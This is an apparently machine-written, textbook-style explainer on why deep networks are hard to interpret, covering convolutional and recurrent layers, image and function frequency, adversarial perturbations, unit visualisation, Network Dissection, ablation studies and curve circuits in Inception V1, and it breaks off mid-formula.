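# Why deep networks are hard to interpret: composed layers, frequency content, adversarial perturbations and transfer

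## What these networks compute and what counts as explaining them

A deep neural network is a function built by composing many simple steps, or layers. Each layer multiplies its input by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a fixed nonlinear function. The result becomes the input of the next layer. Training sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them little by little to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. Convolutional networks are the classic design for images, and recurrent networks for sequences such as text or sound.

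Anyone with a trained network's weights can compute every intermediate value for any input. But researchers still lack a good account of how deep networks compose features across layers, which frequencies their filters capture, why a tiny change to an input can flip the output, and why layers trained on one task are so often useful for another.

### How the layers work

A convolutional layer slides a small array of weights, called a filter or kernel, over an image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the brightness value underneath and sums the products. A colour image has three values at each point (red, green and blue), one per channel, so the filter holds a separate slice of weights for each channel and the sum runs over all of them. In notation close to that of *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026), filter number $k$, of height $h$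 and width $w$, produces at row $i$ and column $j$ the value

$$Y^{(k)}_{i,j} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{c}\sum_{u=1}^{h}\sum_{v=1}^{w} F^{(k)}_{c,u,v}\,X_{c,\,i+u-1,\,j+v-1} + b^{(k)}\Big).$$

Here $X$ is the input, $c$ indexes its channels, $b^{(k)}$ is a constant (the bias) and $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. Without $\sigma$, a stack of layers would reduce to one linear layer. Each filter produces a map of values, and these maps are the next layer's input channels. In this report, a unit is either a single neuron or a whole channel. A unit's activation is its value for a given input, and a layer's activations together form its representation of that input.

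A convolutional layer needs fewer weights than a fully connected one because each output depends on only a few inputs and the same weights are used at every position. In *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, Dumoulin and Visin (2016) write out a 3×3 filter on a 4×4 image as an ordinary matrix. Each of its 64 entries is either zero or one of the filter's nine weights.

A single convolutional layer combines only neighbouring pixels, so a network needs depth to use wider context. A unit's receptive field is the region of the input image that can affect it. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) points out that this region measures 5×5 pixels after two 3×3 layers and 7×7 after three. The receptive field grows faster when layers skip positions (a stride above one) or pool, which means replacing each small patch with its average or maximum.

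The full receptive field is larger than the region that strongly influences a unit, though. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) studied how much a unit's value changes when one pixel changes slightly. A central pixel can reach the unit by many paths through the layers and a pixel at the edge by very few, so influence falls away from the centre roughly as a bell curve. For $n$ layers of $k \times k$ filters with equal weights and no nonlinearity, the curve's standard deviation is $\sqrt{n(k^2-1)/12}$. Twenty 3×3 layers give a standard deviation of 3.7 pixels, in a receptive field 41 pixels wide. The derivation assumes idealised weights, and Luo and colleagues also found that the effective region grows during training, so the figure describes untrained networks better than trained ones.

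A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state $h_t$, from each step to the next. In the plain version the update is

$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b),$$

where $x_t$ is the current input and $\tanh$ squashes each entry to between −1 and 1. The same $W$ and $U$ apply at every step, so a sequence of a hundred steps amounts to a hundred layers with shared weights, and whatever the first step contributed has to survive a hundred multiplications and squashings. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) eases this with a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, and with gates, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1:

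$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\tilde{c}_t$ is a candidate update with the same form as the plain formula. The forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate $i_t$ controls how much of the candidate is added, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the cell state appears in the hidden state. Each gate is a small layer applied to $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$, with its own weights. A forget gate that stays at 0.99 preserves 37% of a stored value after a hundred steps, while one that stays at 0.9 preserves less than 0.003%.

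### Frequency in the image and frequency in the function

Image frequency is how rapidly brightness varies across an image: low for broad shapes, high for fine detail. A single row of pixels is enough to show how a filter selects for it. Take the filter [−1, 2, −1]. On a flat row where every pixel is 5, it gives −5 + 10 − 5 = 0. On the row 0, 1, 0, 1, … its output swings between −2 and 2, four times the swing of the input. In general, a row that follows the wave $\cos(\omega t)$ comes out as the same wave multiplied by

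$$2 - 2\cos\omega,$$

which runs from 0 for a flat region ($\omega = 0$) to 4 for the finest alternation that the pixel grid can hold ($\omega = \pi$). The filter [1, 2, 1]/4 does the opposite. Its multiplier is $(1+\cos\omega)/2$, so a flat row passes unchanged and the row 0, 1, 0, 1 becomes a uniform 0.5. A quarter of the first filter's output plus the whole of the second's restores the original row exactly, so between them the two filters split the image into detail and broad shape and lose nothing.

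The same calculation, a Fourier transform, works for any filter. The combined multiplier for linear layers in sequence is the product of their individual multipliers, which Luo and colleagues' derivation relies on. For example, one pass of [1, 2, 1]/4 halves the amplitude of a wave with a period of four pixels, and a second pass reduces it to a quarter. This rule does not hold when there is a nonlinearity between the layers. ReLU cuts off the lower half of a wave, and the clipped wave contains frequencies that the original lacked, so a list of the frequencies that each filter passes is not enough to describe the network.

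Function frequency, unlike image frequency, measures how rapidly a network's output varies as its input changes. If a photograph brightens evenly from dusk to noon, only its lowest image frequency changes, but a classifier whose label flipped twenty times along the way would have a high function frequency in that direction. Conversely, a network whose output rose in proportion to the contrast of a fine checkerboard would be responding to a high image frequency with a low function frequency. Papers use "high-frequency" for both, but a result about one does not by itself imply anything about the other.

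### Small changes and reused layers

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to an input $x$, chosen so that the output for $x+\delta$ is wrong although the true class has not changed. "Small" needs a measure, and two are standard:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

An attacker may use any $\delta$ whose norm stays below a stated limit $\varepsilon$. The choice of norm can change which of two perturbations counts as smaller. A colour image of 224×224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1. If every number shifts by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, the L∞ norm is about 0.004 and the L2 norm about 1.5. If a single number jumps from 0 to 1, both norms equal 1. The single jump is therefore smaller than the uniform shift in L2 but 255 times larger in L∞. A claim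 that a network withstands small perturbations is definite only if the norm and the limit are specified.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that such failures are not overfitting in the classical sense. The attacked networks do well on fresh test images from the same source as the training data, yet they make mistakes no person would make.

Transfer learning reuses layers trained on one task for another. Engineers can freeze the reused layers, keeping their weights fixed while new layers on top learn the new task, or fine-tune them, letting training continue to change their weights. Success with frozen layers shows that the old representation already held something the new task needs. Success after fine-tuning is harder to interpret, since the old weights may have served only as a good starting point. Attack transfer is a separate phenomenon, in which an image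 perturbed to fool one network also fools a different one.

### What an explanation has to do

One test of an explanation is whether it predicts what the network will do on new inputs. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach other practical goals such as control. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish an explanation's accuracy on the data already seen when it was developed from its fruitfulness, which is its success on data not yet seen. Labelling a unit "dog faces" after looking at the nine images that most excite it shows only that the label is accurate for those images.

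A stricter demand is to predict what happens when someone intervenes on the network. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) borrow the ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual from statistics. Their examples are language models, but the reasoning applies to any architecture. If a simple classifier can read a property off a layer's activations, the property correlates with those activations, but it may be that no later layer uses it. Showing that one does requires changing the activations and observing the output. Even then, the result covers only the interventions and inputs tried. It does not establish what would have happened on a particular input under a change nobody made.

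Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, add that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, had demonstrated this on a system that engineers already understand completely, the 6502 chip of early home computers and game consoles. They simulated the chip's transistors, removed them one at a time, and tested whether the chip could still start each of three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and a few transistors were necessary for just one game. It would be wrong to call one of these few a "Donkey Kong transistor", even if the game cannot start without it, because transistors make up adders and other simple parts, and none of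 them is specific to a game.

Finally, an explanation could be short enough for a person to check. Lipton's strictest notion of transparency, simulatability, requires that a person can step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Deep networks fail this requirement, but he notes that linear models with enough inputs and deep enough decision trees fail it too.

An explanation of a network has to be brief as well as predict the network's behaviour. A copy of the network predicts that behaviour perfectly, with or without interventions, but explains nothing. Brief explanations also have to be tested, because untested ones are easy to produce. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recall a case in which two research groups studied the same algorithmic task and produced explanations of the same model that contradicted each other, though both looked valid.

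### The recipe or the result

If an explanation must be short, the trained weights may be the wrong place to look for one. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) start from the observation that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. People understand the code, teach it and modify it successfully. But according to the paper, nobody can say how the weights distinguish a cat from a dog except by pointing at the weights.

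Lillicrap and Kording's argument depends on whether a network can be compressed into a short description. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Any short list of rules for Go leaves out a great deal that matters. They expect object recognition to resemble Go, because most of what a trained network contains comes from the world, and much of the world consists of particular facts that can't be derived from general principles. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns tend to hold them. As evidence, they cite attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These attempts had stalled at around 100,000 free parameters, far more than a person can read. They conclude that a network is best understood, for now, through its objective, data, architecture and learning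 rule.

The argument is stronger on brevity than on prediction. The training code contains no mention of edges, fur or wheels, and the only way to learn from it what the network will answer for a given photograph is to run it. The same code yields different weights from a different random start. The recipe does support reasoning about changes to it, such as new data or a new loss, which is the use Lillicrap and Kording stress. An earlier paper, *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015), counted the learning rule and the complete training history among the things already known about an artificial network, but still treated what it means to understand one as an open problem.

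Some trained networks can be interpreted. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes a convolutional network that Gonçalves and Welchman trained to judge depth from pairs of images, one for each eye. By tracing the strength and sign of its weights, they found that it worked mainly by suppressing false matches between the two images, not by looking for true ones as one would have expected. Stereo depth is a narrow problem with simple geometry, so the case fits Lillicrap and Kording's concession that simple domains permit simple models. They also allow that someone may yet find a compact language for trained networks, and suggest a severe test of it, which is whether people could use it to write a working network directly, without training.

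In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) take a related but more hopeful view. They argue that the obstacle is complexity, not opacity, because the architecture, data, task and learning rule are all visible, and that a mathematical theory of training is already taking shape. The theory describes coarse statistics of learning. They concede that it will be too low-level to settle questions of meaning on its own, and leave those questions to researchers who study the internals of trained networks.

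### Four questions and the evidence for them

Three papers of 2013 and 2014 posed much of the problem: Zeiler and Fergus pictured what units in successive layers respond to, Szegedy and colleagues reported imperceptible changes that alter a classification, and Yosinski and colleagues measured how well layers survive a move to another task. With the terms above, the questions are these:

- By what computation do the units of one layer arise from those of the layer before, or one hidden state from the last?
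- Which image frequencies do learned filters pass, and which function frequencies does training fit first?
- What is it about the data, the architecture or the training that lets a perturbation of tiny norm change the output?
- What does a representation contain that makes it useful for a task it was never trained on?

Several kinds of study provide evidence, and they differ in what they can establish. Recording unit activity while a network processes images reveals associations between the two. Case studies that trace weights, and cut or rewrite them, can establish a mechanism, but only for one small part of one network at a time. Theory proves what must hold under assumptions that real networks meet only roughly. Tests on filtered or otherwise altered images reveal what the output depends on, but not which layers are responsible. Changing the training data or procedure can reveal why a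 network learns the weights it does, but each condition requires training a new network. Transplanting layers into another network tests how useful their representation is there. Comparisons across many networks can show whether accuracy, robustness and transfer rise together, but networks that differ in one respect usually differ in others too, so a correlation among them has many possible causes.

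## Looking at single units

The most direct way to study a trained network is to pick one unit, run many inputs through the network and see which ones activate it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on network internals, describes the first such studies of modern deep networks as largely manual, with researchers looking at individual units and reporting what they saw. More systematic methods followed, including some that test whether the resulting pictures can be trusted.

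### Pictures of what excites a unit

The simplest way to study a unit is to look at the few photographs, out of a large collection, that activate it most. But a photograph contains many things, and any of them might be causing the activation. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a unit in the fifth layer whose nine strongest image patches seemed to have little in common. It turned out to be responding to the grass in the background.

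They found the grass with a procedure called deconvolution, which runs the network backwards from a single activation. It starts by setting every other activation in that layer to zero. Each layer on the way down then takes three operations:

- Unpooling. Max pooling discards the position of each maximum, so the forward pass has to record it. If a patch held 1, 7, 3 and 2, the 7 goes back to its old position and the other three positions get zero.
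- Rectifying. A ReLU removes negative values, since the activations of the original network were never negative.
- Filtering. The layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, spread each value back over the area it came from.

Repeating this down to the pixels gives an image of the structures that contributed to the activation. In an eight-layer network trained on ImageNet, Zeiler and Fergus saw corners and edges with colour in layer 2, textures such as mesh in layer 3, dog faces and birds' legs in layer 4, and whole objects in varying poses in layer 5. Much of the familiar picture of a hierarchy comes from these results. But the recorded positions come from the photograph, so a reconstruction always resembles a piece of it, and some of the reconstruction's clarity comes from the photograph rather than the unit.

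Activation maximisation does without photographs. It keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied it to the score $S_c$ that a classifier computes for class $c$, looking for the image

$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \|I\|_2^2.$$

The search starts from a blank image, computes how the class score $S_c$ would change with each pixel, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the objective, and repeats. Replacing $S_c$ with the activation of a hidden unit produces an image for that unit. The method uses the raw score rather than the class's probability because the probability also rises when the scores of the other classes fall, and an image that only lowers those scores shows little about the class.

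The penalty $\lambda\|I\|_2^2$ is included because the problem may otherwise have no solution. If a unit only computes a weighted sum $w \cdot I$, more contrast always raises its activation, so without the penalty there is no maximum. With the penalty, the best image is $w/(2\lambda)$, which is a picture of the unit's weights. For a unit deep in a network, limiting pixel values is not enough to produce a recognisable image, because nothing in the objective favours one. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) note in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* that the plain method gives noisy pictures, and that researchers add further constraints until the results look interpretable. The finished picture therefore reflects the constraints as well as the unit. Borowski and colleagues also raise the possibility that networks are sensitive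 to patterns people can't perceive, as adversarial perturbations might suggest. In that case, the noise could accurately show what the unit responds to, and the constraints would remove it.

### Scoring units against labelled concepts

A person still has to interpret what a picture shows. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced that person with a data set called Broden, whose images are labelled for colours, materials, textures, parts, objects and scenes, with most labels drawn pixel by pixel. The method treats each unit as if its function were to outline one of these concepts.

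For unit $k$, it first finds the threshold $T_k$ that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the data set. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the image and marks the pixels at or above $T_k$, which gives a mask $M_k$. It then compares this mask with the annotators' mask $L_c$ for concept $c$, over all relevant images $x$:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

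A unit counts as a detector for $c$ if this ratio, intersection over union, exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit gets the label of the highest-scoring one. A layer's interpretability is the number of distinct concepts its units detect.

The threshold of 0.04 is low, because two regions of equal size reach it if they share 8% of their area. The 0.5% rule partly explains this. If a concept covers 10% of the pixels and the unit's mask covers 0.5%, the ratio can't exceed 0.05 even when the whole mask lies inside the concept. So a passing score means that some of the unit's strongest responses fall on the concept, but the unit may miss the concept elsewhere. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of networks stable.

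Bau and colleagues also had human raters check the labels. The raters saw 15 images with the most activating regions highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of them. The network was AlexNet, an influential early classifier, trained on Places205, a collection of photographs of 205 kinds of scene. In its last convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attribute the low rate for automatic labels in the first layer to Broden's limited stock of simple colours and textures. Both comparisons exclude units for which people could not agree on a description, which were 62 of 256 in the last layer and 39 of 96 in the first.

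A reasonable label can still be wrong. For one unit in the fourth layer, the method gave "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Both labels fit the images, but they imply different responses to a photograph of window blinds.

### Are units better than random directions?

All of this assumes that single units are worth labelling. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had reported that they could not distinguish high-level units from random weighted combinations of them using various methods of analysis. They suggested that meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units.

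Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. At each image position, these units give a vector of 256 numbers. A random rotation $Q$ of this vector replaces every unit with a mixture of all 256. The rotation loses no information, and a following layer that first reversed it would produce exactly the same output as before. The mixtures matched 80% fewer concepts than the units did, whereas they should have matched about as many if meaningful directions were everywhere. With partial rotations, the number of matched concepts fell as the rotation grew.

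This is good evidence against the strong form of Szegedy and colleagues' claim, at least for this layer and for the concepts in Broden. A longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), likewise concludes that units are significantly more interpretable than expected of an arbitrary basis. One plausible reason is that ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes training somewhat more likely to align features with units. The remaining fifth of the matches may also explain Szegedy and colleagues' impression, since someone looking at pictures for random directions would sometimes find a theme.

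But random directions are a weak baseline. The test shows that units do better than an arbitrary mixture, though a carefully chosen mixture might still do better than the units.

### Cells that track quotation marks

Recurrent networks allow the same kind of inspection, with text instead of images. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux kernel source code. They then coloured each character of a passage by the value of one cell, their term for a single entry of the cell state.

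Some cells had obvious patterns. One cell's value started high after each line break and fell with each character until the next, so it indicated the position in the line. Others switched on inside quotation marks, comments, or the parentheses after an "if", and one became more active as code was indented further. The quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back through only 100 steps. Karpathy and colleagues suspect that such cells form on short passages and then generalise to long ones. Several cells had forget gates that were almost always above 0.9, as they must be to store information over long passages.

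These were selected examples. In a blog post from the same year, Karpathy estimated that about 5% of cells had learned something interesting and interpretable, and said he could not interpret a large portion of the rest. He also called many of the readings "slightly hand-wavy", since the hidden state is high-dimensional and largely distributed. He based the estimate on looking at coloured text, so it could be too high or too low. A cell with no visible pattern may still track something nobody thought to look for, or may matter only in combination with others.

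### Testing the pictures

Borowski and colleagues tested whether such pictures help people predict a unit's activation on Inception V1, a standard image classifier. Participants saw reference images that strongly or weakly activated a channel, then had to choose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The reference images were either ordinary photographs or synthetic images made by a leading activation-maximisation method.

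The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images, compared with 50% for guessing. With photographs, which the researchers had intended only as a baseline, they chose correctly 92% of the time, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds faster. If participants guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in 64% of the trials with synthetic images and 84% of those with photographs. A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between experts and laypeople. When participants saw only one strongly activating image instead of several, accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs.

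So synthetic images carry information, but less than an alternative that is easier to produce. The task was also deliberately easy. The two photographs came from opposite ends of the unit's range, to measure how much the pictures could help at best. The experiment doesn't show whether anyone could predict the intermediate activations that most photographs produce.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether a synthetic image can be flatly wrong. They built a unit $A$ that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualisation shows a doughnut. It needs a feather unit $F$, a doughnut unit $D$ and a small added classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the artificial images that arise during activation maximisation. With a large constant $k$, the wiring amounts to

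$$B = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE), \qquad C = \mathrm{ReLU}(F - k(1-E)), \qquad A = B + C.$$

The constant pushes $B$ to zero for a photograph, so $A$ equals $F$, and pushes $C$ to zero during visualisation, so $A$ equals $D$. Geirhos and colleagues replaced the visualisations of the whole last layer of Inception V1 this way, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method, which needs no classifier, adds units with a bias so negative that they stay inactive on photographs and switch on only at the unusually high activations that visualisation produces. In ResNet-50, another standard classifier, this made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer nearly identical without changing accuracy.

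Someone has to build these traps deliberately, so they matter mostly to an auditor inspecting another party's model. For ordinary networks, Geirhos and colleagues tested the class units in the last layer of an unmodified Inception V1, because it is clear what each of these units should respond to. They fed each unit's visualisation back through the network. A good visualisation of a cat should activate roughly the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They scaled the similarity score so that 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. The visualisations therefore activate the right class unit largely through different intermediate activations from those that photographs produce. The test covers only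 class units, so it is weaker evidence about visualisations of hidden units.

They also proved a limit on how well a unit's extremes can predict its other activations. Someone who knows which inputs produce the unit's maximum and minimum activations, and both values, can guess the midpoint for any other input and never be wrong by more than half the range. No other rule can guarantee a smaller error, even given that the unit belongs to a trained neural network.

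To see why, suppose a unit responds only to brightness. Its activation is 0 for black and 1 for white, and never decreases in between. Whether the activation rises steeply just above black or just below white, the extremes are the same, but mid-grey gives 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Guarantees are possible only under strong assumptions, such as that the activation is a linear function of a single input. A known, low limit on how fast the output varies makes it possible at least to tell whether an activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum.

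This worst-case result is compatible with the 82% that Borowski and colleagues measured. The theorem rules out a guarantee that the pictures are informative, but the experiment shows that they often are, at least about the extremes. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

The main obstacle these methods uncovered is that many units respond to more than one kind of input. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) found that units in the hidden fully connected layers of an image classifier tend to respond to a variety of concepts. For one such unit, activation maximisation produced the same hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub wherever the search began. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) calls this polysemanticity, meaning that a neuron appears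 to respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

A unit that responds to both dogs and bathtubs is polysemantic. No short label predicts its activation, and a high activation doesn't show which of the two is in the image. A unit that responds to dogs in many poses is not polysemantic, because "dog" covers all of them. The standard methods can hide polysemanticity. Network Dissection keeps only the best-scoring label for each unit. If a unit responds to dogs at full strength and to bathtubs at 70%, the nine photographs that activate it most may all show dogs.

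One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Much of the later work therefore looks for directions instead of units, with tools such as sparse autoencoders. Barez and colleagues report that researchers had applied sparse autoencoders to models with billions of parameters by mid-2024.

### Whether the network uses a unit

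Zeiler and Fergus found that a unit can respond most strongly to one part of an image while the classifier depends most on another. They slid a grey square over photographs and recorded the activation of the strongest channel in layer 5 and the probability of the correct class. In a photograph of a car, the strongest channel responded to text on the bodywork, but the classifier depended most on the wheel.

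The same gap exists for recurrent cells. Karpathy and colleagues' LSTM predicted line breaks, which came about every 70 characters, much better than a model that saw only the last 20 characters, so something in the network must carry information about position in the line. The line-length cell is an obvious candidate, but the comparison doesn't show that the prediction depends on it. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) describes units that counted the length of the input in networks trained on bracket-matching languages, although the task requires only a count of the brackets still open.

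Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested the connection between preference and use by ablation. They measured each unit's class selectivity as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its mean activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ its mean over all the others. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. They then fixed each unit's activation at zero and measured the damage to the network's loss on test data.

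Selective units were no more important than the rest. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units mattered less. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues point out that they measured selectivity only for classes. An edge detector that responds equally to every class would score near zero, even if its role were clear.

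Averaging over the whole test set can also hide a unit's specialised role. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so removing a unit could make the network misclassify every image of one class and still lower overall accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) raises another problem, redundancy. If two units carry the same information, removing either one does little, even if the network needs one of them. The paper also cites a study in which removing units one at a time gave results that agreed with those of Morcos and colleagues, while removing many together suggested that selectivity helps.

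Ablation can't show whether a network needed to become selective. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how Leavitt and Morcos tested this by penalizing class selectivity in the training loss. The networks did not need to learn selectivity, and in some cases learning it impaired them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) gives evidence, however, that selectivity does matter during the first passes through the training data. A selective unit in a finished network may therefore be left over from an earlier stage of learning, and the images that activate it most strongly would look just as convincing as those for a unit the network still needs.

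## Tracing how convolutional features are built from one layer to the next

Pictures and ablations of single units don't show how a unit's response is computed. The weights do, but a weight between two units is uninformative until one knows what both units respond to. The first layer is an exception, because its inputs are the red, green and blue values of pixels. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) gives this as the reason that researchers often look at first-layer weights and rarely at any others. The same year, in *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed studying deeper layers by working out what the units in neighbouring layers respond to, then reading the weights that connect them. They call the result a circuit, a set of features and the weights between them that together carry out an identifiable computation. Most of their case studies come from Inception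 V1, the classifier that Borowski and colleagues used to test visualisations.

### How a curve unit is wired

The most thorough case study concerns ten units that each respond to curves of a particular orientation. They are in a layer called mixed3b, five layers up from the pixels. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, chose these units because curves are easy to draw and only slightly more complex than edges, which nearly everyone agrees first-layer filters detect. The layer is also shallow enough for a person to follow every connection back to the image.

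A companion article, *Curve Circuits* (2021), explains how the network computes its curve units. Rohin Shah summarises the account in the Alignment Newsletter. Filters for edges at various angles feed rough line detectors. These feed better line detectors and small "early curve" detectors, which then feed the curve units. At each step, the positive weights lie along the tangent of the larger shape. For example, a curve unit has a positive weight from a line detector only where a line at that angle would form part of the curve. Olah and colleagues also found negative weights from early curve detectors that face the opposite way.

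A toy version with three positions and made-up weights shows why this works. Let $L_\theta(p)$ be 1 if there is a line at angle $\theta$ at position $p$, and 0 otherwise. A unit for arches could compute

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(L_{45}(\text{left}) + L_{0}(\text{middle}) + L_{-45}(\text{right}) - L_{-45}(\text{left}) - L_{45}(\text{right}) - 1\big).$$

An arch rises on the left, is flat at the top and falls on the right, so it gives 3 − 1 = 2. A horizontal line matches only in the middle and gives 0. A bowl also matches in the middle but triggers both negative weights, so the sum is −2, which ReLU turns into 0. Two straight strokes that meet in a peak give 1.

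Rotating all the positions and angles together produces a unit for another orientation. The ten real units are roughly rotated copies of each other, as are many of the units that feed them, so understanding one circuit largely means understanding the rest. Shah estimates that this reduces the work by about a factor of 50.

### Do the units really detect curves?

Cammarata and colleagues tested in several ways whether the units detect curves. Activation maximisation always produced curves, even when the objective also rewarded variety among the images. When they rotated photographs that activated one unit, its response faded as a neighbouring unit's response rose. They also drew artificial curves, some of which raised a unit's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average. The units responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and colour and brightness had little effect.

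Angles were a harder test, since a unit might respond to any shape with a suitable orientation. The units responded to angles, but more weakly than to curves, and mainly when one of the two strokes matched the tangent of the preferred curve. The response grew as Cammarata and colleagues rounded the corner. We would expect this if the units add up evidence along a tangent, as the toy unit does.

The evidence from ordinary photographs is messier. Cammarata labelled over 800 image patches by hand without seeing how strongly they activated unit 379. Patches that strongly activated the unit reliably contained a curve in the right orientation. But strong activations are rare, and most of the patches he would have called curves activate the unit weakly or not at all. When each patch was weighted by its activation, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total output.

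Cammarata and colleagues attribute much of the remainder to faint curves that the labeller missed. To look for these curves, they multiplied the previous layer's activations by the weights into unit 379 and visualised the result, which showed subtle curves in many of the disputed patches. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the previous layer's units respond to lines and early curves, so the visualisation is likely to look curved whatever the patch contains.

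Changes to the drawings that a person can barely perceive shifted the activations by several standard deviations, so the label "curve detector" predicts a unit's response only roughly. The ten units also cover orientations unevenly. Units that respond to curves in two orientations help fill the gaps, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes more curve features, recovered with sparse autoencoders.

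### Writing the circuit by hand

Lillicrap and Kording had suggested writing a working network by hand as a test, and the curve researchers tried this on a small scale. Without consulting the original weights, one of them wrote a short Python program that set about 50,000 parameters for hundreds of units across five layers. *Curve Circuits* reports that these units respond to drawn curves roughly as the learned ones do, across a range of radii and orientations. Shah notes in the Alignment Newsletter that they lack the learned units' robustness to colour and texture.

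A picture of a curve is compatible with many mechanisms, including some that respond to quite different things at lower activations. The replacement shows that one particular mechanism, simple enough to write by hand, is enough to produce the response to drawn curves. This test could have failed, because hand-written units with the wrong rules would have responded to the wrong shapes.

Even if the hand-written units behave like the learned ones, the learned circuit may not work the same way, since different weights can produce similar responses. The evidence that it does comes from reading the learned weights. The hand-written units also lack the robustness of the learned ones, so they leave out some of what the learned weights do. Putting the hand-written units into Inception V1 and measuring its accuracy on photographs would be a more demanding test than comparing responses to drawings.

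### Where fine texture meets smooth

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert et al., 2021) describes a family of units that, unlike curve detectors, nobody had predicted. Fifteen units in mixed3a, the layer before the curve detectors, respond when image frequency is high on one side of their receptive field and low on the other. A typical trigger is a sharply focused object, such as the lattice of a microphone, against a blurred background. The units also respond to a brushed metal surface next to a shiny screen, so they are not simply detecting the edges of objects.

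Most of the strong weights into these units come from two groups of units in the layer below, one responding to fine texture and the other to smooth areas. All fifteen detectors draw on the same two groups. Schubert and colleagues separated them with a matrix factorisation, which approximates the weight from channel $c$ at position $p$ as

$$w_c(p) \approx h_c\,S_H(p) + l_c\,S_L(p).$$

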